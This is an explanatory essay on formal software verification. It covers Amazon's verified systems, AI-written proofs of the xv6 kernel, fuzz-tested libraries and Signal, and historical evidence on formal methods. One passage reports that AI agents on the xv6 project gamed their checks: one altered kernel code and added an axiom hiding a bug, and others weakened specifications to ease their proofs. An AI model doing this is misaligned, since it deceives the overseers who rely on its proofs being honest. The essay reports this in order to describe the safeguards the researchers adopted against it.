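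The code that meets this specification is much harder to follow. On Amazon's Graviton2 processor, 64-bit multiplication has about a tenth of the throughput of addition, so the engineers used Karatsuba's method, which replaces some multiplications with additions. Multiplying 23 by 41 the usual way takes four small multiplications. Karatsuba's method takes three: 2 × 4 = 8, 3 × 1 = 3, and (2 + 3) × (4 + 1) = 25. Subtracting the first two results from the third leaves 14, so the answer is 800 + 140 + 3 = 943. The engineers also moved some multiplications to another part of the chip and reordered the instructions by hand, all without changing the specification.

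The table gives Amazon's own measurements of its verified code. RSA is an older method of encryption and signing than the quantum-resistant ML-KEM.

| Operation | Processor | Code it replaced | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA signature, 2,048-bit key | Graviton2 | Amazon's earlier code | From 299 to 541 a second |
| RSA signature, 3,072-bit key | Graviton2 | Amazon's earlier code | From 95 to 127 a second |
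| RSA signature, 4,096-bit key | Graviton2 | Amazon's earlier code | From 42 to 81 a second |
| Curve25519 operations | Graviton2 | Fiat-Crypto | 153% faster on average |
| ML-KEM | Graviton family | Earlier implementations | 2.1 to 2.8 times as fast |

Better algorithms and careful tuning made the code fast. Engineers could have done that work without proofs, but they might not have dared to release the result. Byron Cook, who founded Amazon's verification group, writes in AWS's *An unexpected discovery* that before the company used proofs, such optimisations often needed months of review.

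The Curve25519 work took one person-year, including writing the code and adding it to Amazon's main cryptographic library, AWS-LC. In *Adoption of High-Assurance and Highly Performant Cryptographic Algorithms at AWS*, Kostic, Becker and colleagues (2024) call this a significant investment but "worth it at scale". They cite 50 million secure-connection requests a second. At that rate, a bug affecting one request in a billion would occur every 20 seconds.

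Amazon has since extended the method. For RSA, a tool called SLOTHY found even faster orderings of the instructions, but the engineers left them out because they could not easily verify them. They later verified SLOTHY's orderings for ML-KEM. Kostic and Chapman (2026), in *Formally Verified Post-Quantum Cryptography at Scale*, list 63 correctness proofs for the assembly code of ML-KEM and the related signature scheme ML-DSA. Another 384 proofs show only that the surrounding C code uses memory and data types safely. According to the s2n-bignum documentation, people connected the two sets of proofs by hand, so no machine-checked proof covers ML-KEM from its C interface to the standard.

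### Cedar's proved model and tested code

Cedar is Amazon's language for writing policies about who may do what. In a to-do list application, for example, one policy might let a list's editors read it, and another might forbid interns from creating lists. Cedar's engine allows a request if at least one policy permits it and none forbids it.

The proofs are about a model of Cedar, not the engine that customers run. In *How We Built Cedar*, Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024) describe the model, which is 1,673 lines of Lean, and seven properties they proved about it. One is that a policy that forbids a request always overrides those that permit it. Another is that a policy accepted by the validator, which checks policies before use, never causes a type error, such as comparing a number with a user. The production engine, parser and validator are 15,693 lines of Rust. Every day, the team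 runs millions of random policies and requests through both versions and compares the answers.

The team found four bugs while proving properties of the model and 21 through random testing. Eight of the 21 were in the code that reads and formats policies, most of which has no Lean model. The paper also lists nine bugs that the random tests missed. One was an endless loop in the validator, which the team found while proving that the model always finishes. Another was in the Rust code for `in`, the operator that checks whether a user belongs to a group. An error there is serious because access decisions can depend on group membership. A proof that the Rust code matched the model would have exposed the bug.

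Disselkoen and colleagues considered verifying the Rust code directly but thought the tools were too limited. They could also have compiled the Lean model and used that. It was faster than the Rust engine, with a median response time of 6 microseconds compared with 10. But few programmers know Lean, and the C code its compiler generates is hard to debug.

Cedar is now part of two Amazon services, Verified Permissions and Verified Access, and other companies use it too. The Stack's *Cedar the access control building block that's perfectly timed for AI agents* describes it as having "a small, formally verified engine". Keles objects to this kind of loose description, because the engine itself has only been tested against a verified model.

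### Replacing an engine that nobody had specified

Amazon formally verified the code of the access-control engine behind its cloud. More than 200 services call the engine, over a billion times a second in total. The previous engine was a Java program about ten years old, and its developers were finding it hard to convince themselves that complex changes were safe. Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues spent four years replacing it, as they describe in *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*. They wrote the new engine in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and translated it into Java.

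The implementation is 2,751 lines of Dafny, with another 11,570 lines of specification and proof. One part checks whether a name matches a pattern such as `photo-*.jpg`, where the star stands for any text. The specification tries every length of text for each star, which is easy to understand but can take exponential time. The implementation is more complicated but much faster, and the team proved that the two always give the same answer.

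The hardest part was working out what the old engine did. Its documentation was incomplete, so the team derived a specification from the Java code. Random tests then revealed 13 differences between the specification and the code. During 2023 the team ran both engines side by side on real requests and found 7 more differences, all caused by gaps or errors in the specification. For example, the specification ignored milliseconds in dates, which the team had thought harmless, but the old engine counted them and sometimes reached a different decision. The final version of the new engine agreed with the old one on 10¹⁵ requests.

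The new engine went live in 2024 without incident, and the average time to decide a request fell by 65%. A rewrite of a ten-year-old program might well be faster even without a proof, but the team kept optimising the new engine while comparing it with the old one, and no optimisation ever changed a decision.

The proofs were also hard to maintain. At one stage, most changes to the code or tools broke at least one proof, even when the change had nothing to do with it, and this delayed releases by up to two weeks. The team fixed most of the fragile proofs by spelling out more of the reasoning, which lengthened one module's proof from 300 lines to 1,100.

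### A verified layer under Amazon's virtual machines

Amazon's latest example, the Nitro Isolation Engine, is closer to seL4. It is a small Rust program beneath the company's hypervisor that keeps customers' virtual machines apart. Its developers planned for verification from the start and used Isabelle/HOL to prove functional correctness and isolation. The abstract of *Nitro Isolation Engine* puts the work at about 260,000 lines, more than the seL4 kernel's original proof.

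The engine is always on in servers with the Graviton5 processor, which Amazon made generally available on 10 June 2026. The proof covers only the hypervisor's isolation layer, although Amazon calls the engine the first formally verified cloud hypervisor and InfoQ's *AWS Graviton5 Reaches General Availability with 192 Cores* (2026) repeats much the same claim. It is too early to say much about the engine's reliability in use.

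### What the adopted projects had in common

Small size helped, but being easy to divide into separate parts seems to have mattered more. HACL* generates 135,000 lines of code, about as many as there are in the Hyper-V hypervisor, which Microsoft failed to verify. But an encryption routine and a hash function have little to do with each other, so HACL*'s developers could verify and release them one at a time. Hyper-V's parts were much more closely connected.

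A proof takes less work when the specification is clear. In Galois' *Proving Amazon's s2n correct*, verifiers reduced 103 lines of C for HMAC to three lines of mathematics. Amazon's access-control engine had no such specification when the company replaced it, and about a third of the four-year effort went into testing and validation.

Users also adopt verified code more readily when they don't have to change their own code. Fiat-Crypto replaced a few functions deep inside BoringSSL, and the new access-control engine takes the same inputs as the old one. The web-security library miTLS required users to change their code, and few adopted it. Cedar also needed a new interface, but as a new product it had no existing users to convert.

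How much speed affects adoption depends on what people would otherwise run. Firefox's developers accepted HACL* although the best assembly code was faster, and some engineers choose CompCert over GCC because they would have to turn off GCC's optimisations. Slow verified code can still be replaced, as when Amazon dropped Fiat-Crypto's Curve25519 code once it had a faster verified implementation.

Maintainers seem to want code they can read. Amazon's team wrote a new compiler so that the Java version of its access-control engine would look hand-written and the old engine's maintainers could review it. Cedar's developers went without a proof of the running code, partly to keep that code in a familiar language. Amazon's cryptographic assembly is the exception. It is hard for anyone to read, but its specification can be as short as a × b.

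These comparisons are suggestive at best, because papers about verified software mostly cover projects that found users. Most of the accounts also come from the developers. Outsiders have checked the speed of some of the cryptographic code, but nobody seems to have published a comparison of failure rates between any of these systems and similar unverified ones.

The threat of heavy losses explains who paid for the proofs better than it explains who uses them. A rare bug in Amazon's cryptography or access control could affect millions of customers, and Amazon can spread the cost of a proof over trillions of operations a day. Python's developers had less at stake, since their HACL* code for HMAC is only a fallback, but they got the proof free because researchers and doctoral students at INRIA, Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University had already done the work. A small company can also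 use HACL* for free, but it would have to pay for a proof of its own billing software.

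## Whether cheaper proofs remove the obstacle

In 2009, a small company that wanted to prove its billing software correct would have needed a team as skilled as seL4's for years. Researchers were already reducing the work by automating routine steps, and since 2025 AI has reduced it much further.

### Solvers and generated proofs

Dafny, the language of Amazon's access-control engine, passes most of the proof work to an SMT solver. Take the shop till again, which adds 3 euros at each sale. This Dafny loop rings up n sales:

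```
while i < n
  invariant i <= n
  invariant total == 3 * i
{
  total := total + 3;
  i := i + 1;
}
```

Both `total` and `i` start at 0, and the programmer wants `total` to equal 3 × n at the end. The solver checks that both invariants hold at the start, that each pass through the loop preserves them, and that they give the right total when the loop stops. The programmer does no algebra but has to supply the invariants. The proof fails without the first invariant, even though it looks pointless. The loop stops when i is no longer less than n, so without that invariant the solver could prove only that i is at least n. If i could be n + 1, the total would be 3 euros too high.

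Most developers have never studied the logic behind such annotations, and Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) describes this as a barrier to wider use. Still, Amazon's engineers wrote only about four lines of specification and proof per line of their engine, compared with 19 lines of proof per line of seL4. The theorems differ too much for an exact comparison, and Amazon's proofs often broke after unrelated changes.

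Verus does similar work for programs in Rust. Rust's compiler ensures that while one part of a program can change a piece of memory, no other part can normally use it. A verifier therefore seldom has to prove that two pointers differ, which is the problem separation logic was invented to solve. The case studies the Verus team published in 2024, which include a memory allocator and a crash-safe storage system, contain 6,100 lines of code and 31,000 lines of proof, or about five lines of proof per line of code.

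Cogent is a language from the Sydney group that built seL4. Its compiler turns a program into C and also generates an Isabelle/HOL proof that the C correctly implements the Cogent program. Verifiers can then reason about the Cogent program, whose functions behave like mathematical ones, and ignore C's pointers. The group verified two operations of a file system, about 1,350 lines of Cogent, in 9.25 person-months. That is 0.7 person-months per hundred lines, compared with the group's figure of 1.65 for seL4. But Cogent had no built-in loops, so programmers had to call C code for them, and that code needed separate proofs.

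Halving the cost of a proof helps, but it would not have been enough for the hypothetical room-booking system, whose proof had to cost 80% less to break even.

### Proofs from a writer nobody trusts

Language models can produce arguments that sound right but skip a step. In an ordinary document, a person would have to find the gap, but a proof assistant checks every step. Kleppmann considers proofs one of the best uses for language models because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

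Suppose an AI agent has to annotate the till's loop. It first proposes only `total == 3 * i`. Dafny reports that the final total might be wrong. The agent works out from the message that `i` could have passed `n` and adds `i <= n`, and Dafny accepts the proof. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the error message lists the facts known at the failed step and what remains to prove. The agent may try dozens of repairs, or split the statement into smaller lemmas, before it succeeds. Failed attempts take computing time, but they do not make the final proof less reliable.

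This works only if the agent cannot change what it has to prove. A checker would also accept a proof of a weaker specification, or one that relies on an axiom the agent added. During the xv6 project, an agent stuck on one function altered the kernel's code and added an axiom that hid a bug. Kaashoek and Zeldovich have Rocq list every axiom their main theorem depends on. They also moved specifications and proofs into separate files, because agents had sometimes weakened a specification to make its proof easier.

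Models have improved quickly on verification benchmarks. A "vericoding" benchmark published in September 2025 tested whether models could write programs with proofs from 12,504 formal specifications. They succeeded on 82% of the Dafny problems, 44% of those in Verus and 27% of those in Lean. The problems differed between languages, but Dafny's solver also leaves less for the model to write. On the simpler task of adding proofs to existing Dafny programs, the success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year.

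Agents that can run the checker repeatedly do better still. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has achieved high success rates on CLEVER, a Lean benchmark that also tests whether models can write specifications. Aleph, a prover from the company Logical Intelligence, has solved 99.4% of PutnamBench, a set of university mathematics competition problems. Models can now also work for much longer. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude worked largely on its own for 11 days and wrote 13 million lines of Lean to produce the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem.

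These scores are weak evidence about real software, because most of the problems are short and someone has already decided what to prove. Galois's *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes an early attempt to use Claude Code on larger proofs. Claude Code completed many complicated steps without help, but an expert had to manage the project.

### A Unix kernel in 102 days

Kaashoek and Zeldovich's proof of the xv6 kernel is the best-documented trial on a complete program. The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, which compile to 8,725 machine instructions. Claude Code agents wrote the proofs, while the two researchers set the overall plan and designed many of the specifications.

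Their main theorem describes what can appear on the machine's console. If the user types `echo hello world`, the machine may print only `hello world` or one of a few listed errors. If the user saves a word with `echo again > f`, turns the machine off and on, and types `cat f | grep a`, the result must be `again`, unless one of the listed errors occurs. For the theorem to hold, the kernel must share eight cores between programs, manage their memory, operate the disk and recover its files after a power cut.

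The theorem describes the output of only a few commands. If the user overwrites the shell with `echo xx > /sh`, the theorem allows any output from then on, although the kernel still protects its own data. The theorem also limits what the machine may print without requiring it to print anything, so a kernel that froze at startup would satisfy it. To rule that out, the researchers ran xv6 and saw that it worked.

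The table compares this with the main results for seL4.

| | seL4 | xv6 |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour described | Every system call | Console output for some shell commands, and the kernel's invariants |
| Processor cores | One | Eight |
| Interrupts inside the kernel | Mostly off | On |
| Boot code and assembly | Assumed correct | Proved |
| Compiler | Output checked for most functions | Proof covers the compiled bytes directly |
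| Devices that write to memory | Assumed absent or well behaved | Disk controller included in the model |
| Kernel never gets stuck in a loop | Proved | Not proved |
| Confidentiality | Proved, with restrictions | Not proved |
| Human effort | About 20 person-years | Two people for 102 days |
| Lines of proof | 165,000 | 1.6 million |

The seL4 theorem establishes more about what each system call does and which information the kernel keeps confidential, but the xv6 theorem covers much more of the machine, including most of the items on seL4's list of assumptions.

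If both researchers had worked on all 102 days, they would have spent 204 working days, or just under one person-year. The figures for both kernels include building tools, so xv6 took about 95% less human effort than the other kernel. The researchers paid less than $3,000 for Claude subscriptions, plus rent for several large virtual machines. The subscription price is fixed, so it doesn't measure what the computing cost Anthropic. In the surviving records, which lack about 9% of the sessions, the agents ran for 2,153 hours and read 174 billion tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. Nearly all of these tokens were repeated text that the system had stored.

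AI was not the only reason for the saving. Other people had already built Iris and the Sail definition of RISC-V, and the proof of the file system follows a plan from Perennial, an earlier project that both researchers had worked on. They typed 6,058 prompts, which together contain three times as much text as their paper. Most were short requests to finish a particular proof, but the long ones told agents which abstractions to use. Less experienced people would probably have needed much longer.

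The xv6 proof has 240 lines for each line of kernel code, compared with 19 for seL4. That exaggerates the difference, because tools generated a fifth of the lines and others concern user programs. The part about the kernel has 109 lines per line of code. Machine code requires more detail than C, and the agents also spelled out many steps that a human would leave to an automatic search, so that the proof would check faster. An agent later translated the whole proof into Lean in about half as many lines. The length of a proof used to roughly indicate the human labour in it, but it no longer does for AI-written proofs.

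The work exposed ten bugs in the kernel and one in its text-search program, `grep`. Some were races between cores. For example, if one program deleted a file while another created and deleted one, the kernel could lose track of a file record until the next restart. Two bugs would have caused trouble on real hardware but not in QEMU, the emulator on which xv6 was developed. In one, the processor could run leftover instructions from an earlier program because the kernel did not clear the instruction cache.

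In another bug, the call `kill(0)` marked an unused process record as killed, so whichever program received that record next would die immediately. This broke none of the kernel's invariants, and the researchers noticed it only because they had to write a specification of what `kill` does.

### Fuzz tests as specifications

Anthropic and the verification company Theorem tried to prove a simpler property of far more programs. They started with tests from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that constantly fuzzes open-source libraries. Each test has an entry point, a small function that takes a string of bytes and passes it to the library, for instance by calling an image decoder to open it as a picture. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes using Claude to turn these tests into proofs.

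EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that, for 239 entry points in 123 libraries, Claude proved that the compiled program exits normally on every input smaller than 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.

Choosing "does not crash" as the property avoids much of the work of writing specifications, because it means the same thing for an image decoder as for a spreadsheet reader. The libraries' maintainers had also already chosen which functions to test. Amazon, by contrast, had to reconstruct the behaviour of a ten-year-old engine before it could verify a replacement.

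During this work, Claude found bugs that had gone undetected for years, even though the libraries were already in a fuzzing programme. This is good evidence that proof can expose bugs that testing misses, but weaker evidence that finding them required a proof, because Anthropic also says that AI can now easily find bugs in most software. A fair test would have one set of agents try to prove the libraries safe and another look for bugs directly, with the same computing time for each.

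The guarantee applies only to programs compiled for a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Most phones and laptops use ARM or Intel processors, for which a compiler produces different instructions. If the C code has undefined behaviour, the program may behave differently on those processors. The proofs also do not cover library code that the entry points never reach.

A program can avoid crashing and still give wrong answers. An image decoder that returned a black square for every picture would satisfy a no-crash theorem. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with bugs that break the unwritten rules for how software should work. These bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect, so many of them could remain in a program proved not to crash.

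### Signal's protocol in machine code

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used agents to prove more specific properties of one program, the library behind the messaging app Signal. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, describe proofs of four of them:

- Authentication: the other party in a conversation is who the app takes them to be.
- Handshake secrecy: nobody else learns the key that two people agree on at the start.
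- Forward secrecy: a thief who steals today's keys cannot read yesterday's messages.
- Post-compromise security: a conversation can become secure again after a theft, once the two phones have exchanged new keys.

An agent first drafts specifications in Lean with guidance from people. Other agents then search for proofs on their own, using a formal definition of 64-bit ARM instructions. The system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel checks it against the approved specification. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. People have to trust the 26,000 lines of specifications and processor definitions that these proofs depend on.

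*AlphaProof Code* (Schock, 2026) reports that the process took four weeks and that people had to review only about 1% of the code. Cryptographers had long proved properties of protocol designs. The Signal proofs also cover the code around the encryption routines, where most of the bugs in Cryspen's libraries were. Chaudhuri and colleagues say nobody had previously connected a protocol's security guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation.

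DeepMind also put two previously fixed bugs back into a separate copy of the code. According to Schock, the system proved in both cases that the faulty version was insecure. This was a useful check on the specifications, because a theorem with contradictory assumptions, like the one about SP1's SLTI instruction, would also have held for the faulty versions. But two bugs are a small sample, and both were already known.

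EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the proofs cover a small test program that uses the library for conversations between two people. They do not cover the whole library or app, and they leave out group chats, backups and the screens users see.

Published figures for the size of such projects vary widely. For Signal, Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, mention over three million lines, less than half the paper's figure. For the 123 libraries, Smith's (2026) headline is *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, while Keles writes of a billion. People need to know how many lines they must read and trust, which for Signal is 26,000.

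### The work that remains

The seL4 team spent half a person-year writing its two specifications, about 2% of the work on the kernel and its proof. If AI could do everything else without human effort, people would only have to write the specifications, and the project would still take them about 45 times less work. In practice, specifications take a larger share of the work, because somebody has to find and correct the mistakes in the first draft.

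In Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, Claude helped to formalise a cryptography paper. Most of the human labour went into the definitions and theorem statements, which people reviewed over dozens of rounds. Reviewers can have to audit a thousand lines of Lean for a full cryptographic protocol, but Succinct still found this much easier than checking every argument in the paper by hand. To speed up the review, Claude built a page that displayed each Lean statement beside its English version.

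A careful reader of the xv6 console theorem would have to understand about 4,600 lines of definitions. About 1,600 of them specify what the machine may print, and the rest describe the hardware around the processor. The Sail definition of the processor adds another 21,000 lines, though many projects can share the work of checking it. This is less than 2% of the whole proof, but few customers would read even that much.

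Kaashoek and Zeldovich almost missed a serious mistake of this kind. Near the end of the project, they asked an agent to confirm that the work was complete. It reported that the theorem about recovering files after a crash was worthless, because it assumed that the machine always started with a fresh disk, not the disk as the crash had left it. An agent had recorded this in the project's notes, in a long list of minor details that the researchers had not read in full. The researchers then corrected the theorem and proved it.

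The agents were also poor at inventing abstractions. They first described every file operation in terms of the bytes on the disk, and the specifications became so long and fragile that the agents could not complete the proofs. The researchers then had the agents define files and directories and reason about those instead. On three of the hardest problems, the agents kept adding lemmas for days without getting closer to a proof. Each time, the researchers threw the work away and restarted with a more precise goal, and each problem took three attempts. The researchers concluded that they had not understood these problems well enough when they first assigned them.

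Somebody also has to model the hardware that the verified software runs on. Kaashoek and Zeldovich wrote 77 short test programs to compare their model with QEMU, a real RISC-V board and a simulated processor, and found 35 discrepancies. Many were harmless, but the model's disk carried out requests in the order it received them, while QEMU's disk sometimes changed the order. A driver that was correct for the first kind of disk could have failed on the second, so they corrected the model and repaired the driver's proof. Their first model of shared memory also left out the delayed writes that real processors allow.

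Making it easier to prove an application correct does not remove the need to check the software it runs on, as kirancodes showed by finding a memory error in Lean's runtime.

The effort of maintaining proofs has changed most. Adding one line to xv6 can shift addresses throughout the compiled kernel and break proofs unrelated to the change. Human verifiers would hardly have agreed to repair so many proofs after every recompilation. The researchers moved to a new version of the source 26 times. In the 25 cases with surviving records, the median update took 35 minutes of an agent's time and two prompts. The longest took 12.2 hours because the new version contained an extra check that changed a specification as well as the addresses.

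On seL4, people used to need two or three days to redo the proofs after even a small optimisation. But most of the xv6 repairs were mechanical, unlike the changes to seL4 that disturbed its invariants. Kaashoek and Zeldovich also found changes that disturbed invariants slow. When they strengthened a specification that many proofs used, each round of revision took about an hour and often revealed only one more problem. They sped this up by having several agents criticise a design before anyone tried to prove it. One agent had spent two days failing to redesign the proof of the disk cache. Two others then reviewed its plan about ten times in a few hours, after which it finished the proof in about two hours.

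### Kleppmann's forecast after a year

In December 2025, Kleppmann predicted that AI would make formal verification mainstream "in the foreseeable future". He expected proofs to become vastly cheaper and more necessary, because nobody wants to review all the code that AI writes. He also expected specifications to become the main difficulty, and suspected that the last obstacle would be cultural, with engineers not yet realising that proofs had become practical.

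He was right that proofs would take less human work. When he wrote, a specialist still had to guide each large proof, and he expected full automation within a few years. Within a year, AI agents had proved results about a multicore kernel, 123 libraries and part of Signal. People still choose what to prove and help agents that get stuck, but they no longer write most of the steps.

Suppose AI made both the first proof and its upkeep 95% cheaper for the two invented products, the reduction that the xv6 figures suggest for human effort. Proving each product's software and maintaining the proof for ten years would then cost $100,000 instead of $2 million. The room-booking company, which expected to prevent $400,000 of losses, would gain $300,000. The maker of the medical pump would gain $900,000 even if hospitals and patients bore 90% of the damage, so it would have a financial reason to pay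 for the proof. Cheaper proofs therefore also make it matter less that software companies do not bear the full cost of their bugs. But if the booking company had to spend $300,000 working out what its old system was supposed to do, its gain would disappear.

Kleppmann was too confident about proof checkers. He called it virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past one, but seven months later Lean's kernel accepted an invalid proof.

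Whether verification has become mainstream depends on what one counts. Keles thinks it has, citing the growing number of verification companies and interest from people who lead the development of popular coding tools. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, notes a large rise in internet searches for formal methods over two years and names AI coding as the main cause. Least Authority's *The Growing Use of Formal Verification in Software Security Audits* (2026) says formal methods are becoming more common in audits, though the company sells audits. Jane Street is hiring a formal methods team.

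All this shows that far more people are interested in verification and that some are paying for it, but not that ordinary companies now release their products with proofs. Nobody seems to have counted how many do. The largest published results come from AI companies, which often work with leading verification researchers and benefit from showing what their models can do. A better test of the forecast would be whether a company with no such specialists could verify its own software and keep the proofs working through a few years of changes.

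Some engineers already use the new tools without aiming for a complete proof. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had a model translate a software library into Lean. A couple of short prompts produced 16 sets of changes that fixed bugs and race conditions. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, welcome the result but note that it does not establish that the remaining code is correct. This approach also takes much less work than a full verification, because engineers can start finding bugs before they have specified everything the library should do.

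## Whether formal ideas raise the standard of ordinary code

Most programmers will never write a proof, even an easy one. The last of the four premises is that formal foundations help them anyway, through languages, design methods and habits that began as theory. If so, theory may have made much software more reliable during the decades when verification was too expensive for almost everyone.

### Hoare's puzzle

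Hoare (1996), in *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, tried to explain why twenty years of gloomy predictions had failed. By crude estimates, professional programmers delivered between one and ten errors per thousand lines, and any one of them could in principle bring down a whole system, so it had seemed reasonable to expect very large programs to be unusable. Yet by 1996, with almost no use of proof, telephone exchanges ran continuously on tens of millions of lines of code, with thousands of updates a year. Hoare also cited an analysis of several thousand deaths linked to computers, which attributed only about ten to software errors.

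Hoare gave most of the credit to ordinary engineering. Managers made designers defend each stage of a project to experienced colleagues before starting the next. Good companies treated a failed test as a sign of a problem in how they worked, and fixed that as well as the program. Cheap memory and fast processors let programmers avoid risky tricks, check the same thing twice and restart quickly after a fault. In one type of system, adding programs that found and reset implausible records raised the average time between crashes from hours to months.

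Hoare argued that debugging worked better than expected because most errors are almost never triggered. If users of a large, settled program discover 100 new errors a year, each so rare that it would not occur again for 5,000 years, the program must contain about 500,000 errors. At 100 a year, removing a fifth of them would take a thousand years. The users are still satisfied, because they use the program in much the same way every day and have already found the errors that affect them.

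Hoare gave proof almost no direct credit for making software reliable, but thought that theory had changed how people wrote programs. His main example is structured programming, which uses loops and conditional statements instead of jumps to arbitrary lines. A theorem by Corrado Böhm and Giuseppe Jacopini showed that any program with jumps can be replaced by one without them. According to Hoare, IBM's senior managers needed this theorem before they would make structured programming company policy. Project managers could then tell reluctant programmers to find a way to avoid jumps, knowing that one existed. The logic of programs also helps explain why structured programs are easier to understand. Proofs about them are straightforward, while jumps require extra conditions and more complicated reasoning.

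Hoare's other examples are types and information hiding. In the formula "for every x, x + 0 = x", the name x means nothing outside the formula. The designers of Algol 60, an early programming language, used the same idea for local variables, which the rest of the program cannot read or change. Later languages extended the idea to whole modules.

These influences of theory are plausible, but Hoare did not measure any of them, and he was a theorist looking for them. Programmers might have given up jumps anyway after enough struggles with tangled code. The IBM story is his best evidence, because a theorem seems to have changed a decision there.

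### Hackers and overnight tests

For years Hoare expected that a fatal accident, followed by an expensive lawsuit, would persuade managers to consider verification, but he wrote in 2009 that this had never happened. After a software error destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, the managers first responded by testing more, which was reasonable because a test that ran the faulty code would have exposed the error. A company that was sued could also defend itself by showing that it had followed normal industry practice.

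Hackers made software companies interested in automatic analysis of their code, which accidents had not done, because their attacks occasionally shut down businesses around the world at an estimated cost of $4 billion each time. Hackers also undermine the 1996 explanation of why debugging works. An error that would occur by chance once in 5,000 years is not harmless if an attacker can find it and trigger it every day. Fuzzing has since found many such errors, so Hoare was too pessimistic in thinking that no reasonable testing could remove them.

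When Hoare joined Microsoft after retiring from Oxford, he was surprised to find programmers using assertions, which he had studied as the raw material of proofs. An assertion states what should be true at some point in a program. The programmer of the shop till, for example, could add this line after each sale:

`assert(total == 3 * count);`

Nobody has to prove the condition. The program checks it each time it reaches the line, and stops if the condition is false. Microsoft ran such checks during overnight tests and removed the slower ones before delivery. The checks helped because they revealed a mistake close to where it happened. Without the check, the shop might notice only at the end of the month that its total was wrong, and the programmer would have to search everything that had run since the mistake.

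This is a clear case of a formal idea helping people who don't write proofs, though Hoare gives no figures for how many errors it caught. It also fits his revised view of testing. In 1969 he expected tests to become less and less effective as programs grew. He later decided he had overlooked that rigorous tests drive error-prone programmers, among whom he counted himself, out of the profession.

### Students who chose the harder course

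An experiment can separate the effect of formal training from other changes in fifty years of programming. *Formal methods application* (Sobel and Clarkson, 2002) compared 20 teams of undergraduates, most of them pairs, who wrote programs to schedule elevators. One group had studied how to derive programs from logical specifications and wrote such specifications for the task, while the other used no formal analysis. Only some of the formal teams verified their programs, so the experiment mainly tested training and specification.

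Seventeen teams handed in programs that compiled. All six of the formal teams' programs passed every test, but only five of the other eleven did. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because six failures distributed at random among the 17 programs would all fall in the untrained group only about 4% of the time.

Differences between the students are a more likely explanation. In *Comments on Formal Methods Application*, Berry and Tichy object that students volunteered for the formal courses instead of being assigned to them. The courses were harder and took more time, so the volunteers may have been more motivated or more able. The volunteers' college admission scores were no better than the other group's, but they later answered 36% more questions correctly than the average final-year student on a test of analytical skill. Berry and Tichy doubt that a few courses could have produced so large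 a gap.

The experiment had other weaknesses. The programs averaged 129 lines, and the researchers judged them by only six test cases, though a computer could have generated thousands. Nobody recorded how long the teams worked. None of the untrained teams submitted a design, and some may have started coding at once. The experiment may therefore have compared formal specifications with no specifications at all, and careful notes in plain English might have worked just as well. Clarkson was also one of the students in the experiment.

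In their *Response* (2003), Sobel and Clarkson defended the experiment as valid. They said many of the alleged faults were misunderstandings and others were unavoidable in an educational experiment. The second point is fair, because a university cannot easily force students to take a harder course, but unavoidable faults still weaken the evidence. Berry and Tichy suggest teaching everyone formal methods and then assigning students at random to a formal or informal version of the task. That would test whether using the methods helps on a particular program, but not whether the training improves everything a student writes later, which is what Dongol, Morgan and their colleagues hope for.

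### Two industrial systems and a small trial

IBM made the most famous industrial claim for formal methods. In the 1980s it restructured CICS, a program that banks and airlines use to process transactions, and specified some of the code in Z, a notation based on set theory that Hoare's group at Oxford had developed. IBM said that customers reported 2.5 times fewer problems in that code and that development cost 9% less. IBM and Oxford won a Queen's Award for the work in 1992.

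Finney (1998), in a thesis on measuring the effects of formal methods, found that the published evidence did not support these figures. IBM seems to have compared 37,000 lines that it had specified in Z with the rest of a 768,000-line product, most of which was old code that customers had used heavily for years. IBM had not chosen the Z modules at random. The customer figures covered only the first eight months, before many customers had switched to the new version. IBM estimated the cost saving from the time it would have spent fixing problems, and may have left out the time it spent writing the specifications.

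The better study concerns CDIS, an information system for air-traffic controllers in London. The British company Praxis delivered it in 1992, with nearly 200,000 lines of C. Praxis specified the whole system partly in formal notations, then designed some modules formally and others informally. It gave its fault records to outside researchers, and Pfleeger and Hatton published the analysis. Praxis did little formal proof, so the study tests fairly directly what formal description can do on its own. The table uses the figures that Finney reproduces.

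| | Formally designed code | Informally designed code |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 102,326 | 78,278 |
| Changes per thousand lines due to faults, before delivery | 19.6 | 21.0 |
| Faults per module found in unit testing | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Changes per thousand lines, after delivery | 0.58 | 1.61 |

Before delivery, the formally and informally designed code needed almost the same number of corrections. In the two years after delivery, the informally designed code needed nearly three times as many per line. Even so, Pfleeger and Hatton found no compelling evidence that formal design alone had produced better code. Praxis had used formal design mostly for critical modules and assigned those to its best developers. Much of the informally designed code was for the user interface, where people notice faults quickly. Either fact could explain some of the difference. Tian (2014), in *Empirical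 Software Engineering*, sums up the result as "inconclusive, but some indications".

The comparison may also hide part of the benefit. The researchers found that modules throughout CDIS were unusually simple and independent of each other, whichever way Praxis had designed them, and thought the formal specification of the whole system was the likely reason. If so, the informally designed half benefited too, and comparing the halves would not show that. Simple modules are also easier to test, and Praxis had promised its customer that tests would run every statement. Anthony Hall, who led the project, argues that formal methods work best when used from the start of each activity and that checking a finished program is much less effective. Nobody can test this with the CDIS figures, because Praxis did not build a second version without the specification.

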